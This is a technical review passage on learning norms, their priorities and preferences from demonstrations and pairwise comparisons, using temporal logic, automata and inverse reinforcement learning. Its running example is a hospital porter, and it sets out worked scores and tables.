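Recent work learns preferences over whole sequences of events by asking people to compare the sequences. *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rahmani and Fu, 2025) gives the example of a robot bee that pollinates tulips, daisies and orchids. Its supervisor most prefers that it start with tulips and then pollinate another type of flower. The supervisor ranks two outcomes below this, but neither above the other: pollinating only tulips, and pollinating two types starting with daisies or orchids.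 The worst outcome is to pollinate nothing, only daisies or only orchids.

The data are a supervisor's comparisons of pairs of sequences rather than demonstrations. For each pair, the supervisor can prefer one sequence, be indifferent, or regard the two as incomparable. A demonstration cannot distinguish indifference from incomparability, because the demonstrator has to act in either case.

Rahmani and Fu represent the preferences with an automaton in which each internal state has a rank, and some ranks may be incomparable. Their algorithm learns both the ranking and the goals that it ranks:

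1. Group the sequences that the supervisor considers equally good, and use the stated preferences to order the groups.
2. Build a tree with one state for every beginning of a sequence in the data.
3. Merge states where possible, but reject any merger that would give the same state two different ranks.

Deciding whether an automaton of a given size can fit the comparisons is NP-complete. But if the data cover every transition and contain enough comparisons to tell the states and ranks apart, an algorithm can find the smallest correct automaton in polynomial time.

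They tested it on random sequences for the bee, with ten samples of each size.

| Sequences in the sample | Correct automata if each sequence is compared with a third of the sample | Correct automata if each is compared with half |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 100 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 200 | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 400 | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 700 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Even 200 sequences, each compared with half of the sample, require about 10,000 comparisons, far more than most people would be willing to make. Rahmani and Fu suggest that a future version could choose which pairs to ask about. It would also need to tolerate mistakes, because the current algorithm puts sequences in the same group whenever a chain of "equally good" answers connects them, so a single wrong answer could merge two ranks.

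## When the norms themselves are unknown

In the problems so far, the observer had the norms written down and lacked only their weights or order. A visitor to the hospital may not know the norms either. They can see that porters keep out of certain corridors but have to guess the rule. The survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) describes two main ways to obtain a formula. A person can supply it, perhaps through a tool that translates structured English, or a program can learn it from examples of good and sometimes bad behaviour.

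Kasenberg and Scheutz took the second approach in 2017. They assumed that the demonstrator minimises violation of a single unknown formula, so their method has no weights. Later methods run far faster, but they usually assume that the demonstrator never breaks the rule, so they do not allow for norm conflicts.

### A score against random behaviour

The observer cannot just look for the formula that the demonstrator violated least, because a formula that is always true, such as "the floor is wet or it is not", has a violation cost of zero whatever anyone does. *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (Roy, Gaglione and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem in learning from positive examples alone, where the formula "true" accepts every example without explaining any of them.

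Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore subtract the violation expected from an agent that picks every action at random in the same environment. For m trajectories, the score of a formula φ is

Obj(φ) = Σᵢ Viol_φ(τᵢ) − m × Viol_φ(random).

A negative score means the demonstrator satisfied the formula better than chance, and a formula that is always true scores zero. The method also counts the symbols in each formula, because a long enough formula can fit almost anything. It keeps every formula that no other formula beats on both score and length, and the designer chooses among them.

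The porter's twenty journeys show how the score behaves. Suppose a random porter takes the three routes equally often, and we count violations without discounting.

| Norm | Porter's violations | Random porter's expected violations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never pass through the private ward | 0 | 13.3 | −13.3 |
| Never cross a wet floor | 12 | 20 | −8 |
| Never be overdue | 46 | 20 | +26 |

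The score correctly identifies the first two norms. But "never be overdue" scores worse than a formula that is always true, because the porter accepts delay to keep the other two norms and so is late more often than it would be by chance.

The score measures how far the demonstrator is from random behaviour, in discounted time steps, and takes no account of how well anyone could have done. It is not a likelihood, because it does not give the probability of the behaviour for a demonstrator who holds the norm. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* also uses random behaviour as a baseline, but within a likelihood. Its model demonstrator satisfies the formula with some probability and is otherwise as random as possible. The probability of each journey that keeps the norm is then its probability under random behaviour multiplied by the ratio of the demonstrator's success rate to the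 random success rate. For journeys that break the norm, the multiplier is the corresponding ratio of failure rates.

A random porter stays out of the private ward two-thirds of the time, and the observed porter always did. The record of 20 journeys is therefore 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, times as probable under a norm of avoiding the ward as under random behaviour. For a norm of avoiding the wet floor, which the porter did on 16 of the 20 journeys, the ratio is 1.2¹⁶ × 0.6⁴, or about 2.4. The scores of −13.3 and −8 do not reflect how large this gap is.

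An observer who has a likelihood can also use a prior over formulas. Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, did this for tasks such as setting a table and inferred formulas that were over 90 per cent similar to the true ones.

### Finding the cheapest reading of a trajectory

Kasenberg and Scheutz find the lowest-cost set of time steps to skip using dynamic programming, which builds up an answer one step at a time. The method uses the running totals mentioned earlier, which give the lowest cost of reaching each internal state of the automaton. At each new step t, the algorithm either lets the automaton read the label at no cost or skips the step at a cost of γ^t, which leaves the automaton's state unchanged.

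This example uses the gate norm again, with γ at 0.99. A walker opens the gate at step 0, does nothing at step 1 and shuts it at step 2. A dash marks an internal state that no reading can reach.

| After | Nothing due | Gate due to be shut | Norm broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | – | – |
| Step 0 (opens) | 1 | 0 | – |
| Step 1 (does nothing) | 1 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Step 2 (shuts) | 0.99 | 1.97 | 0 |

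The observer ignores the last column because nothing later can repair a broken norm. The lowest remaining total is 0.99, and tracing it back through the table shows that it comes from skipping step 1. Skipping the opening of the gate instead would have incurred a penalty of 1.

Each row depends only on the row above, so the computation grows linearly with the trajectory's length. A trajectory with twenty steps and three internal states needs at most 120 updates. Before choosing the final internal state, the observer also adds the violation expected from random behaviour after the record ends.

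### What happened and what the demonstrator tried to do

The state-based score uses these totals directly. It depends only on the states that occurred, so a demonstrator with bad luck gets the same score as one who did not care about the norms.

The action-based score is meant to capture what the demonstrator was trying to do. Kasenberg and Scheutz calculate it in three stages:

1. Find the cheapest reading of every trajectory, which pairs each recorded state of the world with an internal state of the automaton.
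2. For each pair, list the actions that the demonstrator took there. For pairs that never came up, list every available action.
3. Work out the expected violation of an imaginary agent that picks at random from these lists, and subtract the expected violation of fully random behaviour.

The third stage repeats the following update until the values settle:

V(s, q) ← Σ_a π(a | s, q) Σ_{s′} P(s, a, s′) min{1 + γV(s′, q), γV(s′, q′)}.

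Here s is a state of the world, q is an internal state of the automaton, π gives the imaginary agent's action probabilities, and P gives the probability of each next state s′. The automaton moves to q′ if it reads the label of s′. The minimum is over two options, skipping the new state or reading it. As before, pairs from which the agent can no longer satisfy the norm keep the maximum cost.

The imaginary agent acts at random wherever the observer has never seen the demonstrator, so a short record from a large environment will make even a careful demonstrator look close to random.

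### SlimChance and CleaningWorld

Kasenberg and Scheutz searched for formulas with genetic programming, which repeatedly recombines and alters a population of candidates at random and keeps the best. They considered only formulas that begin with "always", and did 20 runs with each score. Each run had a population of 100 formulas and lasted 50 generations.

The first environment is SlimChance, described earlier, where trying to reach the good state rarely succeeds. The action-based score found the demonstrator's norm, "always good", in all 20 runs, but the state-based score found it in only two. In most of the state-based runs, the only norm left was "always false", which no behaviour can satisfy.

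The two formulas had the same length and nearly the same state-based score, about −0.31. By the definition above, an unsatisfiable formula should score zero, since all behaviour violates it equally. Kasenberg and Scheutz do not explain the discrepancy. But the recorded states were weak evidence for any norm, because the good state occurred only once.

The action-based score for "always good" was small, at −0.46, because trying to reach the good state barely raises the chance of reaching it. A demonstrator who always tries reaches it 1 per cent of the time, and a random agent reaches it 0.5 per cent of the time. If γ is 0.99, that difference of half a percentage point at every step adds up to about 0.5.

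A longer formula, "at every step, the state is good now or at the next step", scored −0.94 and was among the best in five runs. Each good state satisfies this formula at two steps instead of one, so the benefit of trying doubles. A demonstrator who minimised the violation of either formula would try at every step, so the behaviour is no evidence for one over the other. The better score comes entirely from counting each good state twice.

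The second environment, CleaningWorld, has 77 states. A robot starts with five units of dirt to clean and a battery it has to recharge. The norm is G((X vacuum) U roomClean), or roughly "keep vacuuming until the room is clean". The environment has no randomness, so the three ten-step demonstrations were identical.

| Formula | Symbols | State-based score | Action-based score | Runs in which it was among the best |
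|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always clean | 2 | −208.7 | −72.7 | All 20 with each score |
| Always eventually clean | 3 | −216.9 | −75.2 | All 20 with each score |
| The demonstrator's norm | 5 | −215.8 | −75.1 | None |

The search did generate the demonstrator's norm, but "always eventually clean" is shorter and scores better. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest that the simpler formulas may describe the behaviour better, since they lead to identical trajectories. That is reasonable for this room, but in a room where the robot could also use a mop, the formulas would permit different behaviour, and we couldn't choose between them from the record.

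Some dirt remains in every recorded state, so the demonstrator broke "always clean" at every step. The formula still gets a good state-based score because the robot is assumed to act at random after the record ends, and it is then far more likely to finish the job when one unit of dirt is left than when five are.

An action-based run took about nine hours and a state-based run more than five. If each run evaluated 100 formulas in each of 50 generations, scoring a formula in the action-based run took six or seven seconds. The time for one round of updates grows with the square of the number of states, and Kasenberg and Scheutz accept that the method is intractable for much larger problems. They note that a reward function could express the aim in both environments, and that IRL would probably find it sooner.

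### Demonstrators who never break the rule

If every demonstration satisfies the formula, the observer needs no violation costs, but still has to exclude formulas that permit too much. Roy and colleagues replace the random baseline with a preference for strict formulas. They look for a formula within a length limit that accepts all the examples and cannot be tightened without exceeding the limit or rejecting an example. Their method does not need the model of the environment that Kasenberg and Scheutz use to simulate random behaviour.

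Several recent methods make the same assumption about the demonstrator. *Video2STL* (2026) describes a common version of the task, in which the researcher starts from a template such as "keep the speed below some limit" and finds values that make the expert trajectories satisfy it. *ILCL* (2025) searches for the formula itself with a genetic algorithm, as in the 2017 work, but sets the search against a second program that learns to collect reward within the proposed constraints. In four simulated environments, its learned behaviour violated constraints less than that of the other methods compared.

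In *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2025) define a demonstration as a sequence that achieves the task, and assume that it never breaks a safety rule supplied in advance. They also infer preferences, assuming that demonstrators show preferred behaviour more often. Their algorithm arranges the demonstrations in a tree and merges branches that continue in similar ways, which produces an automaton with a probability on each transition. To keep the learned task safe, it merges two branches only if they leave the safety rule's automaton in the same state.

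For the porter, such an automaton could record that 80 per cent of journeys used the detour. Unlike a weight, that figure cannot be used to predict how the share would change if the detour were longer.

None of these methods could infer all three of the porter's norms. Each of the twenty journeys breaks either the norm against wet floors or the norm against delay, so a formula that all the journeys satisfy can include "never pass through the private ward" but neither of the other two norms.

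### Noise, uncertainty and running time

Some recent methods allow for errors but do not treat them as deliberate violations. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, deal with faulty records, such as those from a broken sensor, by assuming that at most k entries in each trace are wrong. They list every trace that differs from the recorded one in at most k entries. If k is 1, a trace with two steps and two facts per step has five such versions. At least one version of each good trace must satisfy the formula, apart from a small share of traces that may have the wrong label.

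They tested this on a heating and cooling system with the rule "whenever the room is occupied and hot, the air conditioning is on at the next step". In three of four tests, the method learned "whenever the air conditioning is on, the room is occupied", which leaves out the temperature and reverses the direction of the rule. The searches took 6.5 to 73 seconds. The method recovered part of the structure for five of six other rules.

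Correcting a faulty record and skipping a step both involve finding a small change that makes the trajectory obey the rule, but correction treats the breach as a sensor error rather than something the demonstrator did. If a porter really takes a single step on a wet floor, an observer who allows one sensor error per trace will wrongly conclude that the floor was dry.

Roy, Pote and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems*, handle uncertain outcomes by comparing whole strategies instead of single trajectories. Their program tries formulas from shortest to longest and calculates the probability that each strategy will satisfy each formula. If the lowest probability among the good strategies exceeds the highest among the bad ones by more than 0.05, the program sets a threshold halfway between the two. On a simulated frozen lake, where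 the agent moves in the intended direction only a third of the time, one result was "the probability of never falling into a hole is above 0.76". The searches on the lake took 2 to 24 seconds.

Under this assumption, a good demonstrator may break the rule through bad luck but not by choice. The test also classes each trajectory only as satisfying or breaking the rule. In SlimChance, "always good" has zero probability both for a demonstrator who always tries and for a random agent, so this formula could not distinguish them.

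Running time has improved fastest in methods that question a teacher instead of observing a demonstrator. In Roy and Huang's *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), the teacher labels traces as acceptable or unacceptable. The program keeps every formula that fits the labels so far, up to 5.1 million in the tests, and picks traces on which two of these formulas disagree. With a simulated teacher who made no mistakes and any sequence of events allowed, it found a correct formula for all 36 targets after an average of 6.2 questions beyond the first ten traces. The largest targets took about eight seconds each. Raising the limit on formula size by one step increased the time to about 70 seconds and memory use to 3.4 gigabytes.

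### Why formulas and priorities are harder to learn together

The first difficulty is that an observer who tests one norm at a time will reject any norm that the others usually outrank, as with "never be overdue", for which the porter scored +26. Joining the three norms into one formula does not help, because the porter then has 58 violations against an expected 53.3 for a random porter. With weights of 3, 1 and 0.5 for the private ward, wet floors and delay, the porter's total is 35 and the random porter's is 70, so the three norms explain the behaviour well. The observer therefore needs the weights to recognise the norms, but cannot fit the weights until the norms are known.

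Nor can the observer choose the weights that give the best score. The porter's weighted score is

−13.3w_P − 8w_W + 26w_D,

which keeps improving as the first two weights grow and is best when the weight on delay is zero. A likelihood avoids this, but as the fitted weights showed, the porter's record gives little reason to include the norm against delay.

If the formulas are already known, the task is easier. *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2023) ranks known formulas using imperfect demonstrations, giving more weight to those that the demonstrator satisfied by a larger margin. Even then, a norm may rank highest because it was easy to satisfy.

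A second difficulty is that an exception can look like a priority. Suppose the porter normally stays out of the private ward but walks through it to answer an emergency call. The porter also has a norm against arriving late at an emergency. There are two explanations:

- The norm about the ward has an exception, G(private → emergency), and the porter never breaks it.
- The norm is still G ¬private, but the norm against arriving late at an emergency outranks it.

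| Situation | Norm with an exception | Outranked norm |
|---|---|---|
| No emergency | Stays out of the ward | Stays out of the ward |
| Emergency, only the ward route arrives on time | Goes through | Goes through |
| Emergency, another route is just as quick | Takes either route | Takes the other route |
| Emergency, two equally quick paths through the ward, with 2 and 6 steps inside it | Takes either path | Takes the path with 2 steps |
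| Emergency, the route outside the ward arrives one step late | Goes through | Depends on the weights or the order |

Most records will contain only the first two situations, where the explanations agree. The third can distinguish them. Suppose the porter has an equally quick alternative in five emergencies and avoids the ward every time. A porter with the exception would choose at random, so this record is about 32 times as probable if the norm was outranked.

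An observer who assumes that demonstrators never break a norm has to explain any apparent violation as an exception built into the norm. With enough exceptions, a formula can fit any behaviour, for example "never cross a wet floor, except on the third journey". Penalising long formulas discourages this, but G(private → emergency) is only one symbol longer than G ¬private, which needs a priority to explain the same journeys. Comparing the two explanations requires deciding how many symbols a weight should count as, and there is no natural way to do that.

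Asking questions can help. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest giving the demonstrator new environments to act in, and the third situation in the table would be a good choice. Labels like those Roy and Huang use are less suitable. A teacher who thinks the norm was outranked might label an emergency journey through the ward unacceptable because it broke a norm, or acceptable because it was the right thing to do. The observer would need to ask separately whether the porter broke a norm and whether the porter chose the right route.

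Asking people to state the rule is also risky, because they often leave out the exceptions. Roy and Huang tested hints that were almost right, which ruled out as few acceptable traces as possible. When the program used these hints to narrow its search, it found the correct formula in 58 of 100 runs, compared with all 100 without hints.

An observer cannot distinguish some formulas, whatever it asks. Roy and Huang show that two formulas always receive the same labels if they differ only on impossible traces. In their taxi simulation, the observer cannot distinguish "eventually deliver the passenger" from "eventually pick up the passenger and then deliver them". Similarly, if every emergency route that arrives on time passes through the ward along the same path, and every other route is far too late, the exception and the outranked norm predict the same journeys. Their predictions would differ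 if the porter moved to a hospital with more corridors.

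## How the assumption fails and how to detect it

All the priorities inferred so far depend on the assumption that the demonstrator was minimising violation, apart from random slips. People also get tired, miss things, learn and change their minds. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), it is well known that the standard behavioural models in IRL are wrong for most applications. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) works out exactly how far behaviour can depart from the assumed model before the error in the inferred reward passes a given threshold. Skalse and Abate conclude there that very mild departures can cause very large errors.

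Their result is about rewards in general. An observer who already knows the norms has only a few weights to infer, but the porter example shows that these can still be badly wrong even when the model fits the recorded behaviour perfectly.

### A motive missing from the list

Walking takes effort, and avoiding effort is not one of the porter's three norms. Suppose the porter can always take two extra steps before a patient becomes overdue. The detour is then 6 steps longer than the other routes in layout 1, 4 steps longer in layout 2 and 10 steps longer in layout 3. Suppose also that the porter dislikes each extra step and hardly minds being late.

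| | Wet step | Overdue step | Extra step walked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porter's actual weights | 1.58 | 0.075 | 0.6 |
| Weights the observer infers | 1.18 | 0.675 | Not in the model |

With the actual weights, the wet route in layout 1 has a penalty of 4.75 and the detour has a penalty of 3.9, made up of 0.3 for delay and 3.6 for walking. The difference of 0.85 gives the observed 70 per cent of detours. The actual weights also reproduce the frequencies in layout 2, so the observer sees nothing wrong. But if no extra walking were involved, this porter would accept 21 overdue steps to avoid one wet step, while the observer infers a limit of 1.75.

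The penalty for walking distorts the observer's estimates of two norm weights. Every overdue step is also an extra step of walking, so the observer adds the walking penalty of 0.6 to the weight on delay. The two spare steps before the deadline add another 1.2 to the penalty for every detour. The model has no term for a fixed penalty, so the observer accounts for the 1.2 by lowering the weight on each of the three wet steps by 0.4.

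More journeys of the same kind would not reveal the error, because both sets of weights give the same prediction in layout 3 as well. The observer has to separate delay from walking, for example by watching journeys where the patient is not due for another hour. Under the inferred weights, the detour then carries no penalty, so the porter should cross the wet floor on only 3 per cent of journeys in layout 1, whereas a porter who dislikes walking would still cross it on 24 per cent.

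A missing motive is easier to notice if it has nothing to do with the listed norms, as when a porter goes out of the way to see a friend. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) deals with this case. Methods that track uncertainty usually estimate which hypothesis is right, so they fail if none of them is. In the proposed remedy, the robot measures how well any of its hypotheses explains what the person does, and relies less on the person's input when the explanation is poor. For norms, with β fixed at 1, a similar warning sign would be fitted weights that are all close to zero, since the norms would then predict little better than chance. This check would miss the porter's dislike of walking, because the listed norms seem to explain the behaviour very well.

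### Unseen floors and neglected norms

Suppose another porter would never knowingly cross a wet floor to save time, but fails to notice the water on one journey in five. On those journeys, the porter takes the wet route because it seems to break no norm. An observer who assumes that the porter saw the water treats these crossings as deliberate and concludes that the porter will accept one wet step to avoid about two overdue steps.

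The observer cannot use the record to distinguish this porter from one who sees every wet floor, ranks the norms P, W, D and makes a mistake on one journey in five, because any given journey is equally probable for either porter. The length of the detour does not affect how often either one crosses the wet floor, whereas a porter who weighs wet floors against delay would cross it more often when the detour is longer. A bright warning sign could distinguish the first two porters, because it would stop the one who had not noticed the water but not the one who makes mistakes for other reasons. If the observer knows what the demonstrator could see, it is better to run the planner on the demonstrator's map of the building than on the true one.

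People can also know about a norm and not attend to it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give the example of someone who teaches a robot to carry coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the laptop is unimportant or the person was just too busy to think about it. In terms of norms, their model gives each norm its own precision:

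p(τ | w) ∝ exp(−Σᵢ βᵢwᵢvᵢ(τ)).

Only the product βᵢwᵢ affects behaviour, so a norm the demonstrator ignores while acting (βᵢ = 0) looks exactly like one the demonstrator does not care about (wᵢ = 0).

Merker and colleagues infer whether people were attending to a feature from how much its value varies across their demonstrations. If they were, the value should be similar in all of them. To judge whether the observed variation is suspiciously high, the researchers simulate demonstrators who do and do not pursue each feature. The robot then names the feature it is uncertain about and asks for more demonstrations. The final fit uses each set of demonstrations mainly as evidence about the features the person was attending to.

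In a study with a real robot arm, 12 people who had been told all four aims of the task gave extra demonstrations in three conditions. When the robot named the neglected aim, the new demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a normalised scale. The learned reward got worse by 0.018 when people had no guidance and by 0.016 when they first watched the robot perform the task. The improvement is small, and the robot always named the right aim, so the study tested whether naming the neglected aim helps but not whether the robot can detect it. The researchers tested detection in simulation, where it led to better rewards than asking about random features.

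Variation is a less reliable clue when norms conflict. The porter's lateness varies from 0 to 4 steps partly because the detour differs between layouts and partly because avoiding delay means breaking another norm. For a fair comparison, the simulated demonstrators would have to face the same layouts and conflicts.

### Demonstrators who are still learning

The porter's estimated weight on delay depends entirely on the decrease from three wet journeys in layout 1 to one in layout 2. If all the journeys in layout 1 came first, practice could explain the decrease just as well, since a new porter may not yet have known where the detour led. The observer can check for a practice effect by comparing early and late journeys in the same layout, and can keep it from being mistaken for an effect of the layout by alternating the layouts.

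Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove what an observer can and cannot infer from someone still learning. They measure the learner's progress by regret, the total reward lost compared with making the best choice from the start. A no-regret learner may make many mistakes, but its average loss per step falls towards zero.

The observer can work out which action is best in each situation by watching such a learner and guessing that its latest action there is the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and there is only one situation, the total loss from following these guesses is at most 1 more than the learner's regret.

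The observer cannot work out how much better the best option is than the others. The proof uses a learner who always picks the first option. This learner has no regret whether the first option is worth more than the others or all the options are worth the same. The learner behaves identically in both cases, so any estimate must be wrong by a fixed amount in at least one of them, however long the observer watches.

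The problem is less severe when the norms are known, because the same weights apply in every layout. If a porter settles on the detour in layout 1 and the wet route in layout 3, we can infer both a lower and an upper limit on w_W/w_D. We can infer only the lower limit if the porter settles on the detour in every layout.

A learner who keeps making occasional mistakes reveals more. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also consider a learner who chooses by the soft formula and whose reward estimates improve over time. The observer can estimate the reward of each choice from the logarithm of its frequency. If the learner's total estimation error after T steps grows like √T, the observer's total error grows at most like √(T log T), apart from a factor that depends on the rarest choice. If no choice becomes too rare, the observer's average error per step falls to zero.

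This guarantee holds only after the learner has tried every option, so it would never hold for the porter, who never uses the private ward. It also assumes that people make mistakes in the way the soft formula describes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues concede that this is not a good model of limited human reasoning, since a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to know the exact value of every action.

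### Demonstrators who plan badly

If we do not know how people make mistakes, we may still be able to say how much their mistakes worsen their results. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, set a limit on how far each demonstrator's average result falls short of the best possible. They keep every reward function under which all demonstrators stay within their limits, without assuming anything about how likely each mistake is.

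The same idea applies to the porter's weights. We set w_D to 1, so that the shortfall is in overdue steps, and again assume that the private ward is never the best route. In layout 1, the porter's average cost per journey is 0.9w_W + 2.8, and the lowest possible cost is the smaller of 3w_W and 4. The difference between them must not exceed the limit, and the same must hold in layout 2.

| Largest average shortfall allowed | Ratios w_W/w_D that fit both layouts |
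|---|---|
| 0.1 overdue steps | None |
| 0.2 | 1.24 to 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.10 to 1.89 |
| 1 | 0.86 to 2.44 |

The answer depends heavily on the limit, which the observer has to supply. With a limit of 0.2, the ratio is at most 4/3, so the porter's seven detours in layout 1 count as the mistakes, because each would have been very small. The soft formula instead accounts for how often the porter chose each route and gives a ratio of 1.75.

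The method is most useful when there are many demonstrators with different weaknesses, since each new demonstrator can rule out rewards but never add any back. Kim and colleagues prove that the remaining rewards are close to correct if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and their limits are tight. The same holds, even if no demonstrator is good, when every seriously wrong reward is ruled out by some demonstrator's limit. They also construct cases where maximum-entropy and ranking methods stay wrong by a constant amount while the guaranteed error of their own method is arbitrarily small.

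They tested this on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that could serve as shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew about only one portal and ignored the rest. The policy that was best under the reward their method inferred fell short by 0.389 with one demonstrator and by 0.043 with twenty. With a maximum-entropy method, the shortfall barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because most of the combined behaviour ignored any given portal and the method treated this as evidence against using it. Similarly, an observer who pooled the journeys of twenty porters, each of whom knew only one shortcut, could conclude that porters dislike shortcuts.

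The choice of limit is still an assumption, because a limit that is too tight can exclude the true reward. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with a loose limit and gradually tightening it while checking how well the result performs on other data.

### Priorities that depend on context

Fixed weights imply that a norm matters equally on every occasion. But in *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2015) propose that context activates people's norms and that people update them continuously.

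Suppose the porter ranks punctuality above dry floors for urgent patients, and dry floors above punctuality for everyone else. If three of the ten patients in layout 1 were urgent, and one of the ten in layout 2, this would explain all twenty journeys without assuming that the porter made any mistakes. The fitted weights would then describe neither ranking, and we would wrongly attribute the difference between the layouts to the length of the detour instead of the mix of patients. In layout 3, the number of times the porter crossed the wet floor would equal the number of urgent patients.

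If the observer has recorded which patients were urgent, they can fit separate priorities for the two groups. If not, the only sign of the problem is that the porter acts differently in situations that look identical. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Doctors give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure, a quarter of the total, and treatment B to the rest. If nobody recorded blood pressure, an observer using standard IRL would conclude that B is better and that doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time.

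Their method estimates how much information would have to be missing for the decisions to make sense. It first fits one reward function to the whole record, then keeps that function fixed and looks for the smallest adjustments to the reward on each trajectory that make the actions look nearly optimal. In a simulated task where a hidden fact determined whether to go left or right, the adjustments raised prediction accuracy at the fork from 67.9 to 99.6 per cent. The adjustments averaged 1.2 in size for one hidden fact and 2.7 for two independent ones.

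They also applied the method to records of how intensive-care doctors treated low blood pressure. With all the recorded measurements, standard IRL predicted 63 per cent of treatments and the adjustments averaged 5.6 in size. When they hid everything except the time, the average rose to 13.7. Restoring measurements that carried little information about treatment left it almost unchanged at 13.6, so the size seems to depend on how much relevant information is available and not just on the number of measurements.

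The method cannot show that information is missing. Benac and colleagues assume that the doctors are experts who act almost optimally, but explaining a careless doctor's decisions would also take large adjustments. With enough adjustments, the method could explain any record perfectly. Its results are most useful as a reason to ask what the demonstrators knew.

Norms can also change during the record. Suppose a porter takes ten detours and then, in the same layout, ten wet routes. An observer who assumes one order throughout has to treat each journey as a coin toss, so the record has a probability of about one in a million. If the observer instead assumes that the order changed once, and was equally likely to change after any of the first nineteen journeys, the record is about 55,000 times as probable. Contradictions that all fall on one side of a date are a strong sign of change.

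People often announce such changes. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) describes a woman who tells an AI assistant not to share her medical records. After she marries, she says it may tell her husband about her prescriptions. The paper's rules treat the later, narrower permission as an exception to the earlier ban. If she later bans sharing any medical records, the new ban cancels the earlier permissions it covers. A narrow ban limits a broad permission whichever came first. Olson and colleagues infer norms from what people say, not what they do, but an observer of behaviour could use such statements to decide where to divide the record.

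### The purpose behind a norm

A hospital forbids walking on wet floors to keep people from slipping. If a cleaner puts a rubber mat across the wet floor, a porter who walks over it breaks G ¬wet but does nothing the rule was meant to prevent. The observer counts the steps as violations and infers too low a weight for the norm. If the porter takes a detour to avoid spilt oil, the observer sees a violation of the norm against delay that no listed norm explains.

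Arnold and Scheutz argue in *Understanding the spirit of a norm* that no existing proposal in machine ethics, whether based on logic or data, deals with this problem. A rigid interpretation often misses the spirit of a norm, and they consider data-driven methods such as reinforcement learning inadequate for capturing it. They want machines to combine learning from data with common-sense inference.

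The best reply is that the observer can at least correct an explicit formula. If the porter's apparent violations all happen on rubber mats, the observer can see which formula is wrong and replace "wet" with "slippery". *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* similarly argues that a machine with explicit norms can cite them to justify its actions, even when those norms conflict. A machine that has only learned which action to choose cannot represent the conflict, so it cannot explain how it resolved it.

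This reply is sound, but it helps only after someone has noticed the mismatch. The formula gives the observer no reason to look for mats and oil, while a person who knows what floors are for would think of both immediately. Repeated corrections also bring back the danger of explaining every violation with a new exception. The observer can reduce this danger by writing down the norm's purpose in advance and testing a few situations where the wording and the purpose require different actions.

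### Norm followers and reward seekers

A more basic mistake would be to look for norms in someone who has none. In *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018) examined this mistake, with a demonstrator who pursues a reward, and the reverse mistake of using inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) on a demonstrator who follows a norm.

In their first experiment, a robot looks after a sick person and should give care only if the person wants it. At each step, the person signals consent with probability 0.1 and withdraws it with probability 0.1. Between signals, the robot has to remember the last signal. The state contains three facts: whether the robot gave care at the previous step, whether the person has just consented, and whether the person has just withdrawn consent. A planner that knew the norm produced 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each, and a standard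 IRL program learned from them. Over 500 trials, the resulting robot did the wrong thing in 30 to 70 per cent of steps.

Kasenberg and colleagues attribute this to missing memory. The right action depends on the last signal, but any reward defined on the current state and action has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. This explanation doesn't quite fit their own example, because the robot can read its previous action from the state. It will always keep the norm if it obeys each new signal and otherwise repeats its previous action, so a reward for acting this way would produce the right behaviour.

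The form of the rewards is a more likely cause. The IRL program used each of the six states as a feature, which suggests that it rewarded states rather than actions. In this environment, the robot's action affects only whether the next state records that it gave care. Any reward on states alone makes giving care equally attractive in every state, so the best policy is to give care always or never, unless the two are tied. Either policy would be wrong about half the time, which matches the results.

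The three-state example from Arnold and colleagues supports the general claim better, because its middle state contains no information about where the agent came from.

Defenders of IRL can reply that the designer should simply add the missing memory to the state. Kasenberg and colleagues answer that this could happen in three ways:

- The designer could add exactly the facts about the past that matter. But knowing which facts matter to a norm is almost the same as knowing the norm.
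- The designer could include the whole history. The agent would then never be in the same state twice, so it could not generalise from what it had seen.
- The program could work out for itself what to remember. Norm inference already does this, because the automaton for a formula stores exactly the history that the formula needs.

They accept that other programs might also do the last of these, for example by using a neural network with memory, though the memory's contents would be harder to interpret. Their answer is convincing when the norms are unknown, but the disagreement mostly disappears when the norms are known, because the observer can first build the product model and then run IRL on it, as the method for fitting weights does.

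The second experiment instead tested norm inference on reward-seeking behaviour. In each of 50 trials, every cell of a 4 × 4 grid received a random reward, and a demonstrator collected as much reward as it could. Norm inference was then used to find formulas about which cells to occupy, and an apprentice planned to obey them. In many cases, the apprentice earned almost as much as the demonstrator. Kasenberg and colleagues expected norm inference on the consent norm to take a long time and did not run it, so the paper does not compare the methods directly.

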